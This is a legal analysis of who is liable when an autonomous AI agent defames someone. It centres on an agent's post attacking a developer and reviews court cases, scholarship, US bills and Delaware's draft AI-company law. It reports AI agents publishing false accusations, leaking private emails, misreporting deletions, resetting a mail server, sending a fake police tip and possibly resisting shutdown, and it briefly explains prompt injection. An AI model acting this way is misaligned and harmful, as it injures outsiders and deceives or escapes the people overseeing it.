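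Strict product liability in principle requires no proof of carelessness. The plaintiff must prove that a commercial seller supplied a product, that the product was defective when it left the seller's hands, and that the defect caused an injury. The defect may be in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. For design defects, many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, which overlaps with much of what they ask in a negligence case.

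It is uncertain whether a model's text is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on a guidebook, and a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable because product liability covers the physical book and not the ideas in it. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed over the design of the Character.AI chatbot app, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. Under that distinction, a plaintiff would base the claim on the agent's ability to post without asking, not on what the post said.

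The kind of injury is a bigger obstacle, because US product liability law compensates for bodily injury and property damage, and Shambaugh's complaint is about his reputation. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, which helps plaintiffs. But it compensates for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, so it would not cover damage to reputation alone.

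In September 2025 Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, proposed settling the question by statute. Their AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The test for developer liability is harder for plaintiffs to meet than the term "product liability" suggests. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill as making developers liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care" that causes harm.

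Other provisions would make defects easier to prove. According to the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a plaintiff could point to a reasonable alternative design or argue that the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill does not define. A court could also infer a defect without proof of a specific one, if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not caused solely by something else. That would help plaintiffs who cannot examine a model's inner workings. However, the bill's findings, reproduced on congress.wiki, describe a liability scheme that works "without implicating expressive speech". A developer would cite that phrase if someone used the law to sue over a blog post.

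### Walters v. OpenAI

On 19 May 2025, OpenAI won the first US judgment on whether an AI company had defamed someone through its chatbot. Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, granted the company summary judgment, finding no factual dispute that needed a trial.

Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued over an answer that ChatGPT gave to Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns. In May 2023 Riehl was reading about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the document, and ChatGPT replied that it could not open links. When Riehl tried again, it produced a summary in which the foundation accused Walters of embezzling its money. The real complaint had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl found within about an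 hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

Cason ruled for OpenAI on several grounds, each sufficient to defeat the claim:

- The answer was not defamatory as a matter of law, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could make errors, ChatGPT had just said that it could not open the link, and Riehl did not believe the answer.
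- Walters did not prove negligence. He identified no standard of care that OpenAI had failed to meet, and OpenAI had produced evidence of its efforts to reduce errors and warn users. Cason rejected the argument that releasing a system capable of false statements is negligent in itself, since that would amount to liability without fault.
- Walters was a public figure, so he also had to prove actual malice, the stricter standard concerning a defendant's knowledge of falsity, and he had no evidence of it.
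- He could recover no damages. He conceded that the answer had caused him no actual loss, the law did not allow him presumed damages on these facts, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had not asked OpenAI for a correction, as Georgia law requires.

*Walters* is a trial court's decision, so it does not bind other courts. Its facts were also about as favourable to a developer as they could be, since the one person who read the statement disbelieved it and kept it to himself. The negligence ruling is likely to matter more in later cases. Cason held only that Walters had not shown what OpenAI should have done differently, which leaves open whether a developer can be negligent in designing a model. A better-prepared plaintiff could bring an expert to testify about a specific precaution.

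### Starbuck and Wolf River against Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, got further with his suit against Google. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he sued in Delaware in October 2025 over the output of Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini. He alleges that the output falsely accused him of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and included arguments for his execution. He had earlier sued Meta over chatbot output that wrongly placed him at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and later dropped that case.

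On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss Starbuck's suit against Google. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. Adams applied ordinary defamation precedents and found that Starbuck's would, though she described the dispute as opening "a new frontier for defamation law". The ruling means a developer cannot get such a case dismissed at the outset merely because a chatbot produced the words. It also allows Starbuck to seek discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence.

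Adams left nearly everything else open. Starbuck still has to prove that the statements were false and caused harm, and that Google was at fault. Adams also put off the new questions about AI, including Starbuck's allegation that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model. Starbuck's evidence for this came from the chatbot. Adams thought it premature to rule out that the system "can review and understand its own programming", and would not disregard the theory before discovery. However, chatbots' descriptions of themselves are weak evidence. MJ Rathbun also described its own origins, writing that it had deployed itself.

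The bias theory makes *Starbuck* a poor guide to a suit over an agent's post. If Google had set out to harm Starbuck and used its model to do so, it would be at fault in the traditional sense. Nobody suggests that the companies whose models ran MJ Rathbun held anything against Shambaugh.

In *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, a Minnesota solar company is suing over a statement in an AI Overview, the machine-written summary that Google places above its search results. Wolf River says the summary falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices, and linked to pages that contained no such claim. It says customers cancelled contracts after seeing the summary, and it claims at least $110 million in damages. Wolf River sued in a Minnesota state court in March 2025, and Google moved the case to federal court that June. In late 2025 the two sides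 were still arguing over which court should hear the case, and no judge had ruled on whether the summary was defamatory.

*Wolf River* could be a better test of developer liability than the other two cases, because search summaries reach people who did not set out to question a chatbot, and cancelled contracts are the kind of loss that Walters could not show.

### From a chatbot's answer to an agent's post

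All three lawsuits concern systems that answer people who type in a question or search, but an agent's post reaches people who never used the system. Riehl had accepted OpenAI's terms, seen its warnings and watched ChatGPT contradict itself about the link. The readers who followed a link to the attack on Shambaugh had done none of this, and a warning shown to the operator would not have reached them. Even a reader who realised that software had written the post might have assumed its account of Shambaugh's contributions was accurate, since it included figures and details from his public record.

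The first ground in *Walters* would therefore give a developer little help with an agent's post. Arguing that no reader believed the statement would also help little, since many of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side. These comments were about the attack as a whole, so they do not prove that readers believed any particular false fact in it, but they are better evidence than Walters had.

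On publication, though, the difference between chatbots and agents favours developers. When ChatGPT answers a user, OpenAI's own service delivers the words. MJ Rathbun's words went from a model company to the operator's machine and then to GitHub, under the agent's own account. A developer therefore has a stronger argument in an agent case that somebody else published the text, although it has a weaker argument that readers knew to distrust it.

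That second argument would be much weaker for a developer that hosts agents on its own computers and lets them post from its own service, because it would be running the agent as well as supplying it. The developer might invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for content that others provide, but it would first have to show that someone else provided the text its own model composed.

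### "Large Libel Models" and its critics

The most detailed argument that AI developers can be liable for defamation is in "Large Libel Models?" (2023) by Eugene Volokh, a US law professor who specialises in free speech. Volokh serialised the draft on a blog and argued in one post's title that communications can be defamatory even if readers realise there is a considerable risk of error. That is hard to reconcile with the first ground in *Walters*. A newspaper that repeats a rumour can still ruin someone even if it labels it a rumour, and people often act on information they only half believe.

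In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh says the claims that look strongest include those over invented quotations, which a program could check against the source before showing them. They also include claims against a company that keeps communicating an invented quotation after someone has told it about the problem.

The second kind of claim suits chatbots better than agents. A chatbot may repeat the same falsehood to everyone who asks about a person, so the company can block it after a complaint. An agent writes a post once and puts it on somebody else's website. By the time Shambaugh could have complained to a model company, the company had nothing left to withdraw, but the operator could take the post down. Checks before posting are more promising for agents. Software could compare an agent's quotations and links with their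 sources, though this would not catch an unfair inference from accurate figures.

Volokh also takes the drawbacks of liability seriously. Companies would have to spend heavily defending even weak claims, and juries might misjudge expert evidence about whether a safer design was feasible. Insurance might become unobtainable, and new competitors might not survive without it, though rich companies could. Developers might respond by making their systems say less about real people, and users would then lose accurate information as well as false information. That would seriously restrict agents, because an agent that works with people can hardly report on its work without mentioning them.

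A newspaper reporter can check a particular story about a private person more carefully, but a model's developer has to design for every story at once. A reporter also usually knows whether the subject is a public official, about whom the law allows more room for error, while a model may be unable to tell. One response would be to allow negligent-design claims for injuries to people and property but not for harm to reputation. Volokh presents the arguments for this without fully endorsing it. The US legal system usually lets injured people sue over dangerous designs despite the harm to innovation, and it does not encourage driverless cars by giving their makers immunity. Volokh calls choosing the right negligence rule "a hard call".

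John Goldberg, a tort scholar at Harvard, found most of this persuasive but thought that Volokh overestimated how often plaintiffs would win. Volokh reprints his reply in *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*. Goldberg argues that a private person has a strong claim if they can prove that an employer rejected their job application because an AI system had invented something damaging. A private person who learns from a friend that a certain question produces a defamatory answer, but does not know whether anyone else has seen it, will struggle to prove that it caused any harm. Goldberg adds that a prominent disclaimer does not defeat liability outright but may make judges and juries doubt that anyone relied on the answer.

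The comparison partly helps someone an agent has publicly attacked. Shambaugh can point to readers and their comments, and those readers saw the text without a disclaimer. But his case is weaker than the rejected job applicant's, because hostile comments do not show that he lost work or money. Where a court requires proof of actual harm, he would need evidence of distress or of specific damage to his reputation, and a developer could argue that his own widely read account had repaired that damage.

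Goldberg also predicted that Congress might protect AI companies after a few rulings against them, as it had protected internet services with Section 230 in the 1990s. He thought it was more reasonable to fear too little liability than too much. By autumn 2026, however, the main proposals in Washington aimed to make it easier to hold developers liable.

### Washington's proposals in autumn 2026

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, put forward the AI Agent Accountability Act after agents had broken into government and company systems. Accounts from early October disagree about its status. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it.

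The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), gives the fullest account of its terms. Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knowingly let an agent act with reckless disregard for hacking damage. Developers would face the same liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

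The bill would not help Shambaugh, because MJ Rathbun did not hack anyone. It read public pages and posted from its own accounts with its own credentials. But a law on harmful posts could divide responsibility the same way the bill does. Operators would answer for what they knew and developers for what they should have known and prevented, so neither could avoid responsibility by blaming the other.

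Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would go further. On 7 October she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, for comment before formal introduction. Her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, described the act's aim as holding developers accountable for harms their agents cause. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. Those third parties would include a person attacked by somebody else's agent. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

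That last feature would remove the difficulty that defeated Walters on negligence, but it might not survive a defamation case. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not make publishers and broadcasters liable for defaming a private person without some fault. *Gertz* concerned a magazine article on a matter of public interest, and a court might treat an AI company differently. Still, a developer sued under a no-fault statute over a post's content would rely on *Gertz*, and the plaintiff would have to argue that the claim concerned the agent's conduct and not its speech.

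Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing, proposed a more limited form of strict liability. According to LaCasse, it would cover developers and deployers when a cyber incident leads to serious physical injury or death. Ohm also suggested letting people sue under the federal hacking law over attacks by agents. For other harms, he expected much from existing state tort law, which he called "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations in testimony quoted by Roll Call.

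The Trump administration also prefers lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has made a similar argument. On 29 September AI executives signed a White House commitment that makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", so an injured person could not enforce it.

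Lawsuits deter a company only if the law gives someone a claim that can succeed. Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, as warning that existing law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The gap is smaller for defamation, which does not generally require that the defendant intended harm. But a policy that relies on suing "the creators" still needs an answer to the questions about publication and fault that have been postponed in *Starbuck*.

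On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, also told companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". This followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The fake tip is closer to MJ Rathbun's post than a hacked database is, although Anthropic was running the models itself. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force then formally adopted its charter, and *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) described the reporting order as part of its opening work.

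If plaintiffs can obtain incident reports, the reports could help them show that a developer knew its models sent false accusations to outsiders. Companies may want something in return for reporting incidents. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an undated item by the software company Emergent, describes the task force as urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. If that account is right, the concession would cover penalties from regulators but not private lawsuits.

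### Free software, rotating models and the operator's settings

OpenClaw is free and open source, which makes its developers unattractive defendants. Peter Steinberger, a programmer, started it as a personal project. Strict product liability applies to those in the business of supplying products, which may not include a volunteer who gives code away. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into a product it sells can still be liable. Holding volunteers liable for everything strangers do with their code would probably lead many to stop sharing it.

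Developers who give software away can still be liable for negligence. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, but they bind only the people who accept them, and Shambaugh had not accepted one. However, a court would consider what it could reasonably expect of an unpaid project, which might be a cautious default and a clear warning in the documentation.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken the argument from control. A company that serves its model online can correct it or cut off an abusive user. Once people have downloaded the model, the company can do neither, and users can strip out its safety training, a technique 葉 calls model ablation. The developer of a downloaded model can fairly answer only for the model as released. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that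 they strengthen defences and increase transparency.

The plaintiff has to show which model wrote the post, which is difficult when the operator switches models, as MJ Rathbun's did. US courts have sometimes relaxed this requirement. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not prove whose shot had hit him. The California Supreme Court made each hunter show that it was not his. But both hunters had been careless, whereas most of the companies whose models the operator used may have done nothing wrong, so a court would have little reason to make them all prove their innocence. The operator's machine or the companies' records might identify the model, if someone obtains them before they disappear.

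Switching models does not affect the case against the software developer, because OpenClaw ran the agent throughout. The two objections therefore help different defendants. The model companies have money but may be hard to link to a particular post. The OpenClaw project is easy to link to the post, but it may have little money and a good argument that it was not in business.

The operator's settings give both kinds of developer their best defence. A developer could say that it supplied a general tool and that MJ Rathbun's operator made it dangerous through the instructions and access given to the agent. This defence is weaker if the developer could have expected those settings. It is therefore stronger when a user has changed the product by disabling a safeguard against clear advice than when the user has followed the manual and used the product as intended. OpenClaw's sample standing order,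 which ends review after a trial period, would count against the project if an operator had followed it. The developer is most clearly responsible for defaults that the operator did not change.

A jury can divide fault between the developer and the operator, so a court does not have to choose one. Even then, the injured person may not recover the full damages. In California, when several defendants share fault for a personal injury, each pays only its own percentage of non-economic damages, which include injury to reputation. Suppose a jury applying this rule set those damages at $100,000 and assigned 70% of the fault to an operator nobody could identify and 30% to the developer. The developer would pay $30,000, and the plaintiff would have to find the operator to recover the rest.

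## The view that existing law finds no speaker

Some legal scholars think an AI agent can do harm for which nobody is liable under existing law, because the operator and the developer both have good defences and the software cannot be sued. A jury would then have no fault to divide. These scholars consider this a defect in the law and have proposed several ways to fix it.

### Why software makes a poor legal agent

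*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, makes the fullest case that agency law does not fit AI agents. Its first argument is about control. Agency law assumes that one principal directs one legal agent, and even a large firm's chain of command can be divided into such pairs. An AI agent takes direction from several sources. One company trains the model, another may host it and filter its output, a developer adds instructions and tools, and the user makes a request. Outsiders can also take control through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the agent will read. Prompt injection can change how the agent reasons, which a stranger bribing a human assistant cannot do.

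In the MJ Rathbun case, neither the operator nor the companies that trained the models fit the role of principal well. The operator had the right to give the agent orders, as a principal does, but could not see or change most of what shaped its response to them. The companies had more influence over the agent's general behaviour but did not know about its task.

Cheong and colleagues also discuss the duties that a legal agent owes its principal: loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. They cite experiments by Shapira and colleagues (2026) in which AI agents broke all four. Some agents released 124 emails containing private data after a stranger called the request urgent. One said it had deleted names that were still in its working context, and another reset a whole mail server to delete a single email. In a case closer to MJ Rathbun's, an impersonator got an agent to send hate speech to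 its owner's contacts.

The duty of care is also hard to apply to an AI agent. Courts judge a broker or a surgeon against what competent members of the profession do. Benchmarks rank AI models, but a court cannot use them to determine what a careful AI agent would have done. When Mark Walters sued OpenAI, he similarly could not name a standard of care that the company had failed to meet.

However, these duties mainly protect the principal. An employer can still be liable to a stranger when an employee disobeys instructions, so although operators have reason to distrust a disloyal agent, its disloyalty is a weak excuse to offer the people it harms.

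The last part of the argument is that liability does not deter software, a point Desai and Riedl also make. A plaintiff can sue the companies behind the software instead, but then has to find out which of them caused the harm. Without internal records, an outsider cannot tell whether a harmful output came from poor testing, a risk the company knowingly took or a deliberate trade-off against some other danger.

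Cheong and colleagues also doubt that courts can treat AI companies as employers. To decide whether an act was part of an employee's job, courts often look at human failings such as drunkenness or a private grudge. Software has no such failings, so it is hard to say when it has acted outside its job.

### Incentives, monitoring and enforcement

Noam Kolt, who teaches law and computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, reaches similar conclusions in *Governing AI Agents* (2026) by asking how principals control legal agents. Kolt considers the incentives principals offer beforehand, the monitoring they do during the work and the penalties available afterwards.

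Commissions and bonuses work on people who want money. A developer could program an AI agent to value its own money, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Many of an AI agent's failures also come from incompetence, which a bonus does not fix.

AI agents are hard to monitor because they can work faster than anyone can follow, and people often use them for tasks they lack the time or skill to do themselves. A second agent could watch the first but might fail in the same ways. Kolt acknowledges that software can keep far better records than a human employee. MJ Rathbun's log, for instance, listed its searches and the lessons it drew. But a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its behaviour, so such a log is better evidence of what an agent did than of why.

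As for enforcement, a principal can dismiss a human agent, and a court can fine or imprison one. An operator can usually switch off an AI agent, but Kolt warns that this may be expensive where important work depends on the agent, and that some agents may resist. Fines and disgrace have no effect on software unless somebody designs it to respond to them.

Kolt does not conclude that everyone should escape liability, and would look at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. If liability depended on how closely an operator controlled an agent, operators could avoid it by controlling their agents less. MJ Rathbun's operator, who told the agent to respond without asking, would benefit from such a rule. Kolt also questions whether liability should stop at foreseeable harm when the software is so unpredictable.

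### A loss with nobody at fault

Gabriel Weil warns of the gap in criminal cases. Stanciuc quotes him as saying that "no one could be liable under current law" when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Most serious crimes require a guilty mind as well as a harmful act. When an AI agent extorts money unprompted, the software performs the act, and perhaps no person intended it.

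Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, calls AI agents "de facto subjects of law" because their behaviour can comply with the law or break it, even though they are not legal persons. Kolt notes that two state laws, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, already refer to AI models doing things that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them. The laws describe these acts as risks from advanced models and do not make a model criminally liable.

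A civil case can have the same gap. Suppose a retired engineer sets up an AI agent to write a blog about bridge repairs in her county. She tells it to be polite and check its facts, reads every post for three months, finds nothing wrong and stops reading. Later, a contractor ignores the agent's emailed questions, and the agent posts that he bribed an inspector. The accusation is false, and he loses $50,000 in profit on a cancelled contract.

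The engineer intended no attack, and a jury could find that she took reasonable care. The developer had tested its model for false accusations and found them rare. The developer could foresee that the model would sometimes make mistakes, but not this particular one. The agent chose the words, but it has no money and no mind in which a court could find malice or carelessness. California's AB 316 would stop the engineer from pleading that the agent acted autonomously, but the contractor would still have to prove fault, and he would bear the whole loss if he could not.

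Part of this gap is deliberate, because US defamation law protects careful speakers from liability for honest mistakes. A newspaper that checks a story carefully and still gets it wrong generally owes a private person nothing. But such a story often starts with a source who lied or was careless, and the injured person can try to sue that source, while in the engineer's case there may be no such person to sue.

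### Legal duties and personhood for software

One proposed remedy is to place legal duties on AI systems themselves. "Law-Following AI" (O'Keefe et al., 2025), included in the literature review in Raji and Bashir's *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), argues for designing AI agents to obey human laws. Such an agent would refuse an illegal order from its principal. This could prevent some harmful posts, but it would give an agent no reason to withhold an accusation it judged to be true.

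Placing a legal duty on software would not in itself compensate the contractor, because the software could not pay him. It could help him indirectly, because vicarious liability requires somebody to have committed a wrong. If the law recognised that the agent had broken a duty, a court could hold the engineer liable for the breach, as it would an employer, and she would pay. Legislators would need to provide for her liability as well as the agent's duty.

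Limited legal personhood would go further and let an AI agent own property and be sued, much as a company can. Kolt traces the scholarly debate to a 1992 article by Lawrence Solum. The agent would pay the contractor from its own funds, so the amount he recovered would depend on how much money somebody had given it. If its account held $5,000, he would recover at most a tenth of his loss, and the engineer might owe nothing. Kolt quotes the lawyer Curtis Karnow's warning about the temptation to treat software as independent, "thus absolving the humans involved". Air Canada's defence of its chatbot, as the tribunal understood it, would have absolved the airline in the same way.

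Courts would also have to decide what the legal person consists of. MJ Rathbun used several companies' models, one set of instruction files and a few online accounts, and its operator could have copied or replaced any of them. An earlier version of Cheong and colleagues' paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, argues that legal personhood would not make software a suitable legal agent, because trainers, hosts and developers would still steer it.

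### Compulsory insurance

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots and a fund for victims whom no policy covered. It also suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons". In 2020 it proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. The EU adopted neither scheme.

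The strict liability in the later proposal matters because a liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. If the engineer bought a policy and then took reasonable care, her insurer would owe the contractor nothing. Insurance helps when a liable defendant has no money, but in the contractor's case nobody is liable. Making operators strictly liable for false statements would give him someone to hold liable, but it would probably conflict with the constitutional requirement of fault in US defamation law. A public fund could pay him without holding anyone liable, though an official would have to decide which posts were false, and operators or taxpayers would have to finance the fund.

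Compulsory car insurance works partly because cars carry number plates and police can stop them. An anonymous hobbyist could run an agent without insurance and probably never be caught. Insurance may also be hard to buy. Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that insurers were increasingly interested in excluding AI risks.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, is considering a new kind of company that an AI agent would manage. A state committee proposed the legislation in June (Spotlight Delaware, 2026). Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) publicly launched the plan on 14 July in a Fortune article, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* pointed out that Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, would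 run the programme and that John Nay founded and runs Norm Ai, the company building it.

James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to request documents, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* on 19 November that the bill was still a draft and nobody had introduced it in the state legislature.

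The Delaware House of Representatives' draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which has a single owner and an AI agent as manager. Approved applicants could test one for up to 24 months under state supervision. Quinn's example of an AI-run business is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna sets prices, hires staff and posts monthly updates on the shop's blog. If the shop were an AIC and Luna defamed a supplier on the blog, the supplier could sue the AIC itself.

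The draft addresses the software's lack of a legal mind by having courts presume that an AI agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. Courts would also presume that the agent and the company knew any fact the agent held or could derive from its training. The second presumption would help a plaintiff whose true record was in the agent's files. It would help less against an invented accusation, because the agent may hold no fact that contradicts it.

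The draft also makes the AI agent a legal agent of the company, which the Restatement does not allow. But the draft protects the company's owner from the main arguments for operator liability. If the company had adequate capital at the time of the act, the owner would not be liable under agency law or merely because the company was the owner's instrument. The owner could still be liable for their own conduct, for using the company to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, and for letting it do business that they knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose.

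If the engineer's blog belonged to an AIC, the company would therefore pay the contractor, up to the value of what it owned. It would have to hold a minimum amount of cash set by the secretary of state, but the draft gives no figure. If the minimum were $20,000 and the company owned nothing else, a $50,000 judgment would leave $30,000 unpaid. The contractor might recover some of that from the owner, because creditors can enforce the owner's duty to keep the company adequately capitalised. A court would have to reconcile that duty with another clause, under which owners do not owe the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because they own it.

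Only companies and other entities organised in Delaware could apply for the test, so the engineer would first have to form one, and an anonymous operator like MJ Rathbun's would have little reason to. However, some owners may already be able to limit their liability through a company. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez recall Nay's 2023 argument that several states' laws do not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company without a human in charge. If that is right, Delaware's capital rules could leave injured outsiders better off than an ordinary company with no assets would.

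### Acts that people did not choose

Critics of the no-speaker view reply that courts have long held people responsible for acts they did not choose. A dog has no legal mind or money, and the threat of damages does not deter it, but under California's dog-bite statute the owner is liable even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. Because a company has no mind either, courts attribute its employees' acts and knowledge to it.

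*Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), which Cheong and colleagues cite, supports this reply. A Coast Guard sailor came back drunk to his ship, which was in a floating dry dock, and turned wheels that let water into the dock's tanks. The ship slid off its supports, and part of the dock sank. The sailor was not trying to serve the Coast Guard, and nobody there could have predicted what he did. A federal appeals court still held the government liable, because damage by sailors coming and going was a characteristic risk of its activity. A false accusation is similarly a characteristic risk of running an agent that writes about people, whether or not the operator expected one.

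This answers much of the argument from agency law. A court can hold a person liable even if the software is not loyal and does not fear a lawsuit, and it can hold several people liable when several had control. Cheong and colleagues accept the principle that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. They suggest strict liability for defined kinds of harm and shifting the burden of proof to defendants who control the evidence.

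The reply works less well for defamation than for dog bites. Attributing the post to the engineer establishes that she published it, but the contractor must still prove fault regarding its truth. The law attributes an employee's carelessness to the employer along with the act, but it does not recognize carelessness in software, so there is none to attribute to the engineer. Unless a court fills that gap, the contractor bears his own loss. A court could do so by asking whether a human writer who did the same would have been careless, which is roughly how Delaware's presumptions work.

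Weil's warning about crimes also largely holds. A dog's owner is not guilty of assault just because the dog bit someone, and prosecutors usually have to prove the defendant's own guilty mind. They could still charge an operator who recklessly ignored a known danger if the offence requires only recklessness.

The remaining gap mainly protects careful operators like the engineer, who gave sensible instructions and checked the agent's work for months. MJ Rathbun's operator took far less care and would find it much harder to argue that nobody was at fault.

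## Can operators be at fault for a statement they never read?

An operator facing a defamation claim over an agent's post will probably begin by saying, "I did not know what it said." This rarely shows that the operator did not publish the post, since people can publish things without reading them. It is more useful for contesting fault, which US law requires defamation plaintiffs to prove. There, it makes a private plaintiff's case somewhat harder and may defeat a public figure's case altogether.

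### Publishing words one has not seen

Section 577 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law of civil wrongs, defines publication as communicating defamatory matter, intentionally or by a negligent act, to someone other than its subject. New Mexico's jury instruction (NMOneSource, *13-1003. Publication*) uses the same test, and vLex's *7.2.3 Publication* gives it as the law of Arizona.

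A statement needs only one reader to count as published, so an agent's private messages can count as well as its public posts. Defamation law has always covered personal letters and telephone calls, as The Volokh Conspiracy points out. But if two AI agents exchange a false story on a network for bots, the story isn't published until a person reads it.

The negligence part of the rule often concerns carelessness with letters. The deciding question in one New Mexico appeal, also on NMOneSource, was whether the defendant's negligence had let someone other than the plaintiff read a memorandum, in an office where a supervisor routinely went through the incoming mail. In cases like this, the sender knows what the document says but is careless about who will see it. MJ Rathbun's operator, by contrast, knew that the public would see the agent's blog but didn't know what the agent would write there.

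Older American cases leave little room for an operator to argue that an intention to publish has to cover the defamatory words themselves, and not just the blog in general. In *Peck v. Tribune Co.* (1909), a Chicago newspaper printed a whiskey advertisement in which a nurse praised the product, next to a portrait of Elizabeth Peck, who was not a nurse and did not drink. The newspaper suggested that it had not known whose portrait it was. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court that this was no excuse, and quoted an old English remark that whoever publishes does so at his peril.

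The Supreme Court has since required proof of fault, but as a separate element of the claim. Section 558 of the Restatement (reprinted in Yale Law Tech 2021) lists publication and fault separately. So does the draft of the next Restatement, which the Institute's members approved in 2026. According to ALI's *Torts*, the draft's section on fault concerns fault "with respect to the falsity of a defamatory statement". The operator's ignorance of the words is therefore relevant to fault rather than publication.

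Publication is harder for the plaintiff to prove when the operator never gave the agent a way to post publicly. Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy the files on a computer, and the agent finds an old password and uses it to post an accusation on a forgotten blog. The operator did not mean to tell the public anything, so the plaintiff would have to show that the operator was careless to leave the password where the agent could find it.

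### Why an operator is not a bookshop

An operator who has published the post may still claim a distributor's protection. Under section 578 of the Restatement, anyone who repeats a defamatory statement is as liable as the person who first made it. Section 581 makes an exception for someone who "only delivers or transmits defamatory matter published by a third person". Such a distributor is liable only if they know, or have reason to know, that the matter is defamatory. Under section 12, having reason to know means having information from which a reasonably intelligent person would infer the fact, without any duty to look for that information. An operator with this protection would usually win unless somebody had complained or the agent had a record of similar posts.

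The California Court of Appeal applied the protection in *Osmond v. EWAP, Inc* (1984), in which the actor Ken Osmond sued a chain of adult bookshops for libel. The court ruled for the chain because a business that merely passes on other people's libels is liable only if the plaintiff proves malice, and Osmond had not produced enough evidence of it.

Operators can argue that, like booksellers, they handle more text than they can read and do not choose the words. In *Smith v. California* (1959), an obscenity case, the Supreme Court refused to let a city punish booksellers for books whose contents they did not know, because shops would then stock only what they had inspected and the public would have fewer books. Similarly, an operator who had to read everything its agent wrote would run a much less active agent.

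But section 581 covers matter that a third person has published, and software is not a person. The operator might argue that the model company is the third person, but the company sent the text only to the operator's machine, where nobody read it, so there was no earlier publication for the operator to pass on. The exception works fairly well for bookshops because the injured person can still sue the author and the publishing house. If it applied to an agent's own writing, the injured person would often have nobody to sue. An operator who picks an agent's subject, tone and website is less like a bookseller than like a newspaper owner who appoints an editor and doesn't read the articles before they are published.

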